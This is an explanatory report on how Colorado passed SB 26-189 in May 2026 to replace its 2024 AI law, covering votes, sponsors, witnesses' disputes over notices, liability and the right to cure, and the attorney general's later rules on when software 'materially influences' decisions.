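The list of provisions that take effect early also seems to contain a mistake. It includes section 1706(6), which covers adding parties to a lawsuit and has no obvious reason to start early. In the March draft, 1706(6) gave the attorney general power to write rules on "materially influences". The bill moved that power to 1706(5), and whoever wrote the amendment probably used the old number. If the list is read literally, the attorney general's power to clarify the act's most important definition begins only on January 1, 2027, the day companies have to start applying it.

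## How did the bill pass both chambers in under two weeks?

Woodruff reported that Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on the evening of Friday, May 1, 2026. Polis signed it 13 days later. The groups that had blocked earlier rewrites had already agreed on most of the text, and few lawmakers wanted to reopen a deal they had not negotiated. The legislature adopted six amendments, mostly to correct dates and wording.

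The dates and votes in this table come from the Colorado General Assembly's page for the bill.

| Date | Stage | Vote | Amendments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, May 1 | Introduction in the Senate | | |
| Tuesday, May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5 to 0 | L.001, L.002 |
| Wednesday, May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7 to 0 | J.001 |
| Wednesday, May 6 | Senate second reading | No count listed | L.003, L.004 |
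| Thursday, May 7 | Senate third reading, then introduction in the House | 34 to 1 | |
| Friday, May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11 to 0 | L.006 |
| Friday, May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10 to 1 | |
| Friday, May 8 | House second reading | No count listed | |
| Saturday, May 9 | House third reading | 57 to 6, two not voting | |
| Tuesday, May 12 | Senate accepts the House change and passes the bill again | 34 to 1, both times | |
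| Thursday, May 14 | Governor signs | | |

Each chamber held second and third reading on consecutive days, which is as fast as the rules permit. Both held second reading by "special order", which lets a chamber debate a bill at once instead of waiting for its place on the calendar.

### Why the bill came so late

Lawmakers introduced the bill more than six weeks after the working group released its draft. Nearly every member of the group wanted revisions, and the introduced version differed from the draft in many small ways, so bargaining and redrafting probably took up much of that time.

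Rodriguez also sought a larger change. According to the Denver Post story in the Miami Herald, he tried privately to bring back impact assessments, with some legal protection for companies that completed them. He said the assessments were the main sticking point for venture capitalists and startups, since small firms would struggle with them more than large ones. He thought his idea would have been a "nice way to go", but dropped it because it could have broken the agreement.

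Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told the Post that this was the wrong choice, because an assessment can catch bias before it keeps someone from getting a loan or medical care. Jim Samuel, a professor at Rutgers University, preferred disclosure. He argued that data will always reflect human bias and that adjusting it has unintended consequences. His argument is stronger against adjusting a system than against assessing one, and Rodriguez was trying to restore only the assessments.

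Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, an earlier AI bill, with nine days left in the 2025 session, and it died partly because critics thought it was rushed. SB 26-189 had only 12 days, but most of its text had been public since March.

The late start also left lawmakers no time to negotiate a different deal, and passing nothing would have left the 2024 law in place.

### Who sponsored it

The bill's four main sponsors were all Democratic leaders. Senate Majority Leader Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman carried it in the Senate, and Majority Leader Monica Duran and Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House. Leaders have considerable control over when their chamber debates a bill, which matters a great deal in the last two weeks of a session.

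Another 41 lawmakers from both parties cosponsored the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's signed act. They came from every side of the 2025 dispute. They included Titone and Rutinel, who had carried the 2024 law in the House, and Baisley, who had tried to repeal it. All four sponsors of the industry-backed bill from the August special session also cosponsored: Lindstedt (who had since moved to the Senate), Carter, Amabile and Frizell.

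Baisley, one of the legislature's firmest opponents of regulation, was glad that industry leaders "can live with this and can still work in Colorado" (The Sum & Substance, *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*).

### Three days in the Senate

The first hearing began just after 2 p.m. on May 5 and lasted about an hour and a half. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses. Many wanted amendments, but none asked the committee to reject the bill.

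A year earlier, Rodriguez had handed a committee an entirely new text minutes before testimony began. This time he and Coleman brought two short amendments, and the committee adopted both without objection:

- **L.001** set January 1, 2027 as the general effective date, with a few provisions taking effect as soon as the governor signed.
- **L.002** replaced "other law" with "existing law" in six places in the section on liability.

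Rodriguez proposed the change of date, amendment L.001, at the first hearing, although Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* described it as a last-minute amendment that pushed back much of the bill. It gave companies no extra time before their new duties began, because the introduced bill already had those duties starting on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the legislature's estimate of the bill's cost. The amendment postponed the rest of the act, including the repeal of the 2024 law.

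The committee then approved the bill 5 to 0. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) called the unanimous vote surprising after the failures of 2025.

The Senate Appropriations Committee spent about two minutes on the bill the next morning. It adopted amendment J.001, which gave the Department of Law (the attorney general's office) $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, and sent the bill to the full Senate.

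The changes to the text that afternoon were also small. On second reading, the Senate adopted two amendments from Rodriguez. L.003 reworded the exemption for insurers and their affiliates, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*. L.004 corrected the wording of the effective-date clause that the committee had added the day before.

The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on May 7, compared with 28 to 7 in its final vote on the 2024 law. Rodriguez told senators that the new bill was "not everything I would have wished for" and that business and consumer groups had not gotten everything they wanted either. He still thought it would go further than any other state's law in telling people when AI was involved in a decision about them.

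### What the bill cost

The first fiscal note, dated May 4, put the cost at $120,596. The Department of Law then lowered its estimate of the work involved, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's revised note of May 6 put the total at $56,286, which includes the $46,190 in J.001 and $10,096 for employee insurance and similar expenses that the state pays through its main budget.

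The money covers two-fifths of an assistant attorney general's time for one year, to consult interested groups and write the rules. Both notes estimated no cost in the following year. Staff expected few additional complaints and assumed the department would investigate them with its existing resources. Lawmakers therefore added money to write the rules but none to enforce them, even though Weiser had warned in 2025 that enforcing the earlier law would be a huge task.

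The committee's budget plan had set aside $42.3 million for other legislation, and SB 26-189 used about 0.1% of it. A sum that small was unlikely to hold up the bill, even in a year of tight budgets.

The estimate may be too low for state agencies that use this kind of software. In 2024 the legislature's staff assumed that SB 24-205 would cost agencies nothing, because most state systems that decide on benefits follow rules programmed by people, and staff thought the law did not cover those systems. Many ordinary software products have since added generative AI, and by August 2025 Polis estimated the cost of compliance at nearly $5 million a year.

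The new law might also cover some of the older systems, because its definition of automated decision-making technology does not require AI. The fiscal note still assumes that the existing state budget is enough, and leaves agencies to ask for more money in later years.

The revised note also says that the sections on disclosures, consumer rights and enforcement take effect when the governor signs. L.001 listed only single subsections within those sections, such as the ones requiring the attorney general to write rules. A company that relied on the note could have concluded that it owed applicants notices from May 2026, more than seven months too early.

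### Two days in the House

The House received the bill on Thursday, May 7. Its Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 0 on Friday morning, and the Appropriations Committee approved it about three hours later. Titone, who in May 2025 had stalled until midnight an attempt to delay the 2024 law, seconded the motion in Appropriations.

Bacon told the Judiciary Committee that the sponsors' thinking had changed since 2024. The earlier law would have required developers to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. She said it made more sense for developers to explain their systems to the deployers, who are responsible for using them correctly.

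The Judiciary Committee made the only change in the House, amendment L.006, which again corrected the effective-date clause. Rodriguez had drafted that clause before Senate Appropriations inserted its funding section, so the section numbers no longer matched. Read literally, the Senate's version would have withheld the money for writing the rules until January 1, 2027, the deadline for adopting them. L.006 made the money available as soon as Polis signed the bill. It also specified that the law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, whereas the earlier wording referred only to the act's "effective date".

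This minor correction had one important consequence. Because the House had changed the text, the Senate had to vote on the bill again.

### Why so few lawmakers tried to change it

In 2025, three attempts to rewrite or delay the law in the regular and special sessions produced only a short postponement. Frizell attributed the 2026 bill's speed to the subject's importance, saying in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, "It just flew through, because everybody knows how important it is." But the subject was just as important in 2025, and two other bills on important subjects failed in 2026, one to encourage the building of data centers and one to restrict it.

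The Denver Post's explanation is more convincing. It reported that only a few lawmakers had taken part in the negotiations since 2024, and that the real contest had been among technology companies, hospitals, schools, investors and consumer groups. Those groups had shown the previous August that they could block a bill. Once they had agreed on a text, a lawmaker who amended it risked losing a group's support with only days left to win it back.

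According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), supporters made the same point at the first hearing, warning senators that significant amendments would undo six months of work. Polis had also promised in March to support the group's framework, so lawmakers had little reason to fear a veto if they left it unchanged.

Some legislators voted for the bill even though they wanted a stronger one. Mabrey supported it in committee and on the floor while complaining that it was far too weak. Before the final vote, Bacon told the House that the bill was a small step forward, but that anyone who had worked on it would probably agree it did not go far enough.

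### The vote marked "PERM"

The House voted twice on the bill at third reading on May 9. The legislature's page lists the 57 to 6 vote that passed it and a 50 to 13 vote marked "PERM", which the page doesn't explain.

The label probably stands for permission to offer an amendment after second reading, when bills are usually amended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2026) uses the same label for a motion at the third reading of another bill, on reducing administrative burdens. The House rejected that motion 20 to 43 on April 28.

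The Denver Post reported that on May 9 someone briefly tried to amend SB 26-189 beyond the terms of the deal, then voluntarily dropped the attempt. This fits the official record, which shows that the House approved the "PERM" motion and then passed the bill without amendments. Most likely, the House agreed to consider an amendment and its sponsor withdrew it. Neither the Post nor the legislature's page names the sponsor or describes the proposed change.

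The 50 votes are poor evidence that the House wanted to change the bill. The bill's own sponsors, Duran and Bacon, voted yes, according to the list of names on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website. So did Mabrey, who wanted stronger rights for consumers, and at least five Republicans who did not support the bill. Some cosponsors from both parties, including Republican Jarvis Caldwell and Democrat Andrew Boesenecker, are not listed among the yes votes. Many members may simply have been willing to let a colleague make a case.

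### The eight opponents

Seven lawmakers voted against the bill on final passage, six in the House and one in the Senate. The Denver Post counted eight opponents across all the votes, all Republicans.

The eighth was probably Representative Scott Bottoms. He cast the only vote against the bill in the House Appropriations Committee on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) for that meeting. He and Representative Bradfield were most likely the two members who did not vote when the House took its final vote the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2026) on a sports-betting bill lists both as excused that morning, and neither is among the 57 who voted for SB 26-189.

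If so, the six House members who voted against the bill included Representatives Bradley, Brooks, DeGraaf, Luck and Suckla. All five voted for the "PERM" motion, so they were present that day, but they are not on the list of members who voted for the bill. The sixth opponent is on neither list of yes votes, so comparing the lists does not identify that member. According to the Post, the only Senate vote against the bill on May 7 came from a Republican.

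The opponents' reasons are unclear. The Denver Post, The Colorado Sun and The Sum & Substance quoted no opponents in their reports on the bill's passage. Most of the criticism in those reports came from people who wanted stronger rules, including some who voted for the bill.

### The last vote and the signing

The Senate took up L.006, the House's correction to the bill's dates, at about 1:30 a.m. on Tuesday, May 12. It accepted the change and passed the bill again, 34 to 1 on each vote. The session was due to end on Wednesday night, and the bill would have died if the Senate had not voted by then.

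The Colorado Sun reported that two years of argument had ended "with little fanfare". Rodriguez told the paper, "Everybody lost and everybody won."

Several accounts leave this vote out. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189, the AI decision law that rewrites the rules* (2026) treated the House vote of May 9 as the last legislative hurdle. Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers approve rewrite of landmark AI law addressing algorithmic discrimination* and the Denver Post also reported that the bill would go to Polis after the weekend. The legislature did not send it to him until May 12. The official record dates the signing to May 14, though some accounts give May 20.

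Polis had 30 days to act on the bills that reached him at the end of the session. He signed SB 26-189 the day after lawmakers adjourned, with its four sponsors beside him, and it was the first bill he signed after the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In the same article, Rodriguez said that his 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

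The same report quotes Polis as excited "to lower the cost of doing business in Colorado" and in favor of "the minimum amount of regulation" that achieves the best outcome. The quotation follows a description of another Rodriguez bill he signed that day, which requires state agencies to review their rules every five years, so he may have been talking about that bill rather than the AI law.

Coleman said he had once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later under the name James and got it. He wanted to make sure technology did not discriminate against applicants in the same way.

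## Who backed the bill, who wanted it changed, and who got their way?

Nobody testified against SB 26-189 at its first hearing, on May 5, 2026, but almost half the witnesses asked lawmakers to change it. Unions and several consumer advocates wanted a stronger bill, while some technology groups wanted a lighter one. Lawmakers made none of the main changes that either side requested.

The Colorado General Assembly recorded these positions at the Senate hearing:

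| Position | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Support (12) | ACLU of Colorado; Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition (two witnesses); Community Economic Defense Project; Colorado Consumer Health Initiative; Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union; Colorado Association of School Executives; Colorado Hospital Association; American College of Emergency Physicians, Colorado chapter; Colorado Technology Association (two witnesses); Michelle Dally, as an individual |
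| Amend (10) | Colorado Chamber of Commerce; CWA Local 7799, a union; Boulder Area Labor Council; Consumer Reports; Data & Society Research Institute; Towards Justice; The Women's Foundation of Colorado; Consumer Data Industry Association; American Innovators Network; Jed Brown, as an individual |
| Neutral (1) | Berrick Abramson, the working group's facilitator |

Business and labor each had members on both sides. Membership in the governor's working group seems to explain the positions better, since several supporters had helped negotiate the draft and wanted to protect it. One of them, Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, asked senators to thoroughly vet any change proposed from outside the group, Woodruff reported.

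Loren Furman of the Chamber, another member of the group, was an exception. She praised the bill's balance, and news reports of the hearing do not mention any particular change she wanted.

Other groups put their concerns in writing. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, told the committee that it did not oppose the bill's intent but found parts of the text unclear.

The House Judiciary Committee heard similar arguments on May 8. Kim Brown Wilmsen, chair of the Colorado Technology Association's board, called the bill more workable than the 2024 law and said it better reflected the difference between developers and deployers. Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, said the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states, according to The Sum & Substance.

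### Should companies have to look for bias?

The AFL-CIO objected most to the loss of the 2024 law's risk analyses, impact assessments and reports. Its communications director, Robert Lindgren, said workers would have less protection without them. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute, asked the Senate committee to require developers and deployers to audit their systems every year and report the results, according to The Sum & Substance. Her proposal went further than the 2024 law, which required impact assessments only from deployers and let them keep the results on file.

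Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in a Denver Post story, reprinted by the Miami Herald, that the 2024 law tried to make AI systems safe before anyone used them. He said SB 26-189 puts more of the burden on individuals, who learn that a company used a system and can try to correct a bad decision afterwards.

Companies replied that they could not afford the old requirements. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations, said the new bill would be easier for small businesses to comply with, mainly because they would not have to assess their systems as extensively.

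Rodriguez, who had privately tried to bring the assessments back, offered another defense of the bill without them. He told The Sum & Substance that liability would give companies a reason to check their products for harm before selling them. A developer that might have to pay part of a discrimination award does have that reason, but the threat depends on people suing, and bias might show up only when someone compares results for hundreds of applicants.

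Liability can also discourage testing. If the Denver retailer tests its ranking program and finds that it disadvantages women, a rejected applicant's lawyer may use the results against the retailer. The proposal that Rodriguez abandoned would have given some legal protection to companies that completed assessments, which might have eased that worry.

Neither assessments nor audits made it into the act. Rodriguez said at the Senate hearing that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" beyond telling people about a decision.

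### Should individuals be able to sue?

Jed Brown, a computer science professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, expected the law to generate many complaints because studies had found widespread discrimination by automated systems. He told senators that the attorney general's office lacked the resources to handle them and recommended a private right of action. Others at the hearing also raised the office's limited resources, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026).

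Representative Javier Mabrey supported private suits, telling the House that these systems are "black boxes" that consumers, and sometimes even the companies that make or use them, do not understand.

Lawmakers funded the rules but not enforcement, which supports Brown's point about resources. His prediction of very many complaints is less certain, since people can't complain about a system unless they know a company used it.

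Existing discrimination law already lets a rejected applicant sue if she thinks a program discriminated against her. A private right of action under SB 26-189 would have also let her sue over breaches of the act's own duties. If the retailer never told her about the program, for example, she could have sued over the missing notice without proving discrimination.

This is also why the idea alarmed businesses, which had fought hard to keep it out of the bill. Even a small firm that hired fairly could have been sued over a faulty notice. Lawmakers could have limited that risk by capping damages or allowing suits only when someone was harmed, but Mabrey's colleagues did not adopt any form of private suit.

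EPIC criticized the act for leaving individuals unable to enforce their new rights in court.

### Should companies get a chance to fix violations?

The right to cure was the only major disputed provision that both labor and startups asked lawmakers to change, and they wanted opposite changes. Unions wanted to remove the 60-day cure period immediately, while some technology groups and investors wanted to keep it beyond 2030.

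Jade Kelly, president of CWA Local 7799, said the cure period took away one of workers' primary protections against discrimination. Dougherty said it would stop the state from holding bad actors accountable. Both overstated the problem somewhat, since the cure period does not delay an employee's own discrimination suit, and the attorney general can skip it for knowing or repeated violations.

The unions' argument is stronger for ordinary violations. Suppose the retailer fails to notify applicants for a year because nobody there has read the law. If the attorney general decides the violation can be cured, the retailer can start sending notices within 60 days and avoid a penalty. The people it rejected during that year get little from this, and other companies learn they can wait to comply until the attorney general contacts them.

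Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network called the cure period a "critical Band-Aid" for companies adjusting to new rules. He was especially concerned about small developers whose products much larger companies would use. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist who had served in the working group, told Colorado Politics that a startup founded in two years' time might not know which disclosures applied to it. He said it deserved the same chance to correct a mistake as an older company.

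Burrows was right that a fixed end date favors companies that start early. But there will always be new companies, so his argument would justify keeping the right forever. A startup founded in 2029 could also learn from the attorney general's rules and two years of other companies' experience.

Rodriguez replied that by 2030, companies that build this technology should know whether they are giving people a disclosure. He called an indefinite right to cure a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He kept the right to cure and its end date, so neither the unions nor the startups got what they wanted. Rodriguez's own preference shaped the text more clearly here than in any other dispute at the hearings.

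### Would explanations expose trade secrets?

Andrew Wood of the technology group TechNet warned that requiring companies to tell rejected applicants the types and sources of data used about them could force companies to reveal proprietary information. He wanted companies to explain only the categories of information behind a decision. Categories and types of data differ little in practice, so the main effect of his request would have been to drop the requirement to disclose sources.

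A data source can be commercially valuable if, for example, a developer has found that an unusual data set predicts which tenants will pay their rent. A competitor could copy the idea after reading one explanation. But the source is also useful to a rejected applicant. If a background-check company gave the landlord a false record, she needs to know which company it was, or she may correct the landlord's copy and then run into the same error at the next apartment.

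The bill's trade-secret exception already addressed much of Wood's concern, and the bill did not require companies to reveal a system's code or how much weight the system gave each fact. Consumers may have more reason than developers to worry about the exception, because the company initially decides what counts as a secret.

Some witnesses wanted the bill to require more disclosure, not less. Lawmakers rejected both positions and left the sources in.

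Supporters sometimes described fuller explanations of decisions than the act guarantees. In Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Representative Jennifer Bacon said that people denied housing, a job or health care "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) uses the same phrase. The act does not expressly require companies to disclose those criteria.

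Rutgers professor Jim Samuel made a similar assumption when he told the Denver Post that he would need an explanation if a lender rejected his credit application.

### Did "massive amounts of money" decide it?

Rodriguez told the Senate committee that the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing at the Capitol, and he blamed that spending for the failure of his 2024 law. Woodruff's report does not include a dollar figure.

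Lobbyist registrations for the 2024 bill, which FastDemocracy lists by client, offer a partial test. There are more than 150 entries, though some clients appear several times because they hired several lobbyists or because a firm and its staff registered separately. The registrations list who paid for lobbying and each client's position, but not how much anyone spent, either on the 2024 bill or on replacing it.

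Among the large technology companies, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce registered to seek amendments, while most entries for Meta and Amazon list them as only monitoring the bill. Business associations openly opposed it, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association.

But many of the clients were outside the technology industry, including hospitals, banks, insurers, airlines and cable companies. The hospital chain AdventHealth alone had at least seven entries. These organizations were more likely to be deployers than developers. The registrations therefore support Rodriguez's claim that the bill attracted a great deal of paid lobbying, but they do not show that technology companies paid for most of it.

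The AFL-CIO first opposed the 2024 bill, but by 2026 it was defending that law's requirements against repeal. Dougherty registered against the bill on April 12, 2024, then changed his position to "amending" on May 4 and to "monitoring" two days later. His entries give no reasons, and the federation may have opposed the original bill because it thought the bill was too weak.

Spending may have helped industry defeat the August 2025 deal and win its main demands in the working group. But school districts and the attorney general had their own objections to the 2024 law, and TechNet and the American Innovators Network did not get the changes they wanted in May 2026.

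In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by The Denver Post, 74% of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Rodriguez also mentioned polling when he defended the bill. The polling gave lawmakers a reason to pass something, but it didn't measure whether people would prefer impact assessments to notices.

### Why did Palantir leave Denver?

Business leaders who said the 2024 law was hurting Colorado had a prominent example in Palantir, then the state's largest publicly traded company, which moved its headquarters to the Miami area in February 2026. The Sum & Substance stated as fact in its report on the May 5 hearing that Palantir had left because of the AI law.

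The company did not say that when it announced the move. Its full post on X was "We have moved our headquarters to Miami, Florida," according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Its new official address was in a shared office building in Aventura, north of Miami. The Capitolist's *Palantir Relocates Corporate Headquarters From to Miami* (2026) reported that Palantir senior counselor Shon Manasco also announced the move at a defense technology conference in Florida that day.

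Polis said he had received no warning and did not know what the announcement meant for jobs in the state. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that he thought as many as 600 people worked for Palantir in Colorado, directly or indirectly. It also described local protests over the company's work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but did not say that the protests had caused the move.

The best evidence for the business leaders' explanation is a secondhand account of Palantir's annual report. Particle News' *Palantir Moves Headquarters to Miami, Lists Aventura Office in SEC Filing*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, says the Denver Post found that the report named Colorado's AI law as a regulatory risk. This suggests the law concerned the company, but public companies list many risks in their annual reports, and naming one does not mean it caused them to move.

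Moving would also have been a poor way to escape SB 24-205, because the law applied to companies that did business in Colorado, wherever they had their headquarters. If Palantir sold a high-risk system to a Colorado employer, it would have had the same duties in Miami as in Denver. Its executives may still have left because they disliked the law or worried about what Colorado would regulate next, but the company's announcement does not support either explanation.

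### How each side judged the result

The Colorado Technology Association called SB 26-189 "meaningful progress" and a compromise that was more workable for startups and small businesses. Before the bill passed, Peetz said businesses considered it "slightly better" than the 2024 law. The Northern Colorado Legislative Alliance, a business group that had registered against the 2024 bill, supported the replacement, according to the Fort Collins Chamber (2026).

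Several companies and trade groups planned to keep making their case while the attorney general wrote his rules. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, submitted comments to him in July.

Labor's public response to the bill varied by speaker. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's legislative director, welcomed it as "a good first step" on behalf of the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, the coalition of labor and civic groups, The Colorado Sun reported. Dougherty had been much harsher a few days earlier when he testified for the AFL-CIO itself. A union can welcome a new way to hold developers responsible and still think the law as a whole protects workers badly. The coalition also included groups that had helped negotiate the draft, so it was less free to criticize the result.

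Hall, whose organization belonged to the coalition, told the Denver Post that Colorado was going from a walk "back a little bit to a crawl". He still thought the bill would help make companies accountable.

Rodriguez took comfort in Colorado still being the only state to have passed such legislation, as he told The Colorado Sun. That is fair if he meant a law requiring notice across so many kinds of decisions. But Illinois already required companies to notify people about some uses of AI, and Connecticut had just passed a law aimed mostly at bias in employment, the Denver Post noted.

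Bacon told the House that the bill was "not a leap" but "a hop" in the right direction. She expected lawmakers to return to the subject, particularly the privacy of the data these systems use.

Mabrey said he was voting yes because some regulation was better than none. He objected that lawmakers had spent too much of the debate on keeping Colorado attractive to an industry that seemed more interested in helping employers cut jobs than in creating them. He promised to force another debate in the 2027 session and seek stronger protections.

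## What did lawmakers leave to the attorney general's rules?

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to write two sets of rules by January 1, 2027, the day companies' duties begin. One set covers what a company must tell people after a decision goes against them. The other covers their rights to correct their data and ask for human review. The act also lets him write rules on its other provisions, including when software "materially influences" a decision.

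The Colorado General Assembly's summary mentions only the first set, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) treats both sets as mandatory. Attorney General Phil Weiser also wrote rules on the optional subjects.

### From the first questions to the adopted rules

Weiser's office began with a paper of open questions in June 2026 and took informal comments until July 13. CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms, warned that the act's "broad statutory language" could disrupt routine business and hiring. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the office's use of its power to protect consumers (EPIC, *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts*, 2026).

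The attorney general's office filed its first full draft on August 11, together with rules for a separate new law on chatbots. On its web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by September 23 that would take account of comments received by September 4. The revision, called the interim draft, was almost two weeks late. Jordan Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, dates it to October 6.

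The public hearing was on October 26, the last day for written comments. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes that day. Kara Williams testified for EPIC, which wanted stronger rules.

Weiser adopted the rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter (Staney, 2026). On December 3, Staney described them as adopted but not yet final. The difference could affect the deadline in the xAI case, where the company has 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking" to ask for an injunction. If November 19 counts as final adoption, the deadline is December 17.

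### Old disputes, reopened

The working group and the legislature agreed on some broad phrases without settling what those phrases required. For example, the act requires a company to describe its software's role in a decision, but doesn't specify how much detail to give. Mayer Brown noted that the working group had already recognized in its March draft that the right kind of notice could vary, and had left the details to the attorney general. Groups that had lost an argument at the Capitol could therefore make it again to his office.

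The biggest change in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was to require a specific statement of the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. Under the act alone, the Denver retailer could probably tell its rejected applicant that a program had ranked her without saying why she came 212th. The 2024 law had promised applicants these reasons, but lawmakers left that promise out of the act that replaced it.

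Citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was one of the main reasons, the retailer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If the program had inferred her social class from her past jobs and her neighborhood, the retailer would have to tell her that too.

The draft also made the right to correct data more useful by letting the applicant ask the retailer to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result.

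A company that could not explain how its software influenced a decision would be breaking the law. That would discourage companies from using systems they don't understand, much as SB 25-318 would have done in 2025 by banning systems whose users could not give accurate notices.

Another old dispute was over whether companies must disclose their data sources. TechNet had wanted lawmakers to drop that requirement. The August draft instead required companies to name every source, including whoever had originally supplied a data broker. The interim draft kept the requirement to name sources, and the Chamber objected.

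The act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data. Crenshaw argued that "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because a company can describe the categories of data it used and also name its sources. He was more convincing on the practical difficulty, since a retailer may not know where its software vendor's data broker got a particular record.

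Lawmakers deliberately left testing out of the act, but the Colorado Department of Law raised it in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The department asked whether developers should have to give customers the results of any tests they had run, or state that they had run none. Such a rule would not require developers to test for bias, but few would want to state in writing that they had run no tests.

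Crenshaw complained that several provisions of the interim draft went beyond the act. The department claimed broad authority for its rules, citing the new act, the state's general consumer protection law and the rulemaking section of the 2024 law. It may have cited the 2024 law as a precaution against the apparent numbering mistake in SB 26-189, since that law gives the attorney general another basis for defining "materially influence" before January 1.

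### When does software "materially influence" a decision?

Most of the act's duties apply only if software materially influences a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In August the department published two proposed standards for applying this test and asked the public to choose between them. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

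Under both standards, the department would start by presuming that a program had materially influenced a decision if the program had scored or ranked someone, the person making the decision had seen the result, and the decision was consistent with it. The department would presume the same if the program had screened the information that reached the decision-maker. The company would then need evidence to the contrary.

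The standards differed on what counted as a trivial factor and on how a company could rebut the presumption:

- **Standard 1** treated an output as trivial only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". Other factors could matter more without making it trivial. A company could show, for example, that the manager had recorded her own judgment before seeing the score, or had never looked at it.
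- **Standard 2** treated an output as trivial if it was not a "substantial factor", which could be the case if other information "played a significantly larger role". A company could show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision, and had the authority and knowledge to make it.

Suppose another applicant to the Denver retailer ranks 12th. A manager looks at the ranking, interviews her, reads her work samples and hires the candidate who ranked first. Under Standard 1, the law would probably cover the program, because the manager saw the ranking before deciding and it was more than a trivial factor. Under Standard 2, the retailer could argue that the interview and work samples decided the outcome. The applicant who ranked 212th would be protected under either standard, because nobody looked at anything except her rank.

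Standard 2 took the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 law but used it more narrowly. Under Standard 2, even an output that actually affected the outcome, not just one that could have, might be too minor to count.

Standard 2 also moved Colorado closer to California, whose rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California regulates a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a business if a person understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Rodriguez had proposed a similar test in SB 25-318. Under Standard 2, however, the company would have to prove that its human reviewer had done the review.

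The interim draft adopted Standard 2. The Chamber supported that choice but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw wrote that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer may agree with a program for her own reasons. He wanted the department to remove the condition that the program's output be "consistent with the outcome" of the decision and to make independent human review the main test.

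Crenshaw was right that agreement between a person and a program doesn't prove influence. But the presumption only settled who had to produce evidence, and the employer knows how its manager made the decision, while the applicant has no way of finding out. He also claimed that the draft seemed to remove the incentive to conduct human review. That is hard to accept, because a properly documented review was one way to rebut the presumption.

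The Chamber also asked the department to exclude programs that apply fixed cutoffs set by people, because such programs have no discretion. But the act's definition doesn't depend on discretion, and it can cover a program that follows a simple formula.

EPIC and its allies had the opposite worry. According to EPIC, Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Under Standard 2, for example, a company that believes it can rebut the presumption may decide that the law doesn't cover its program and send no notices. Applicants would then have no reason to complain, and the attorney general might never ask for the evidence.

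The adopted rules appear to keep the main features of Standard 2. Staney describes an example from the rules that resembles the case of the applicant who ranked 12th. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at the AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Evidence that she had "the time reasonably necessary" to look at other information is useful, but this could be a problem for companies that bought the software to save time.

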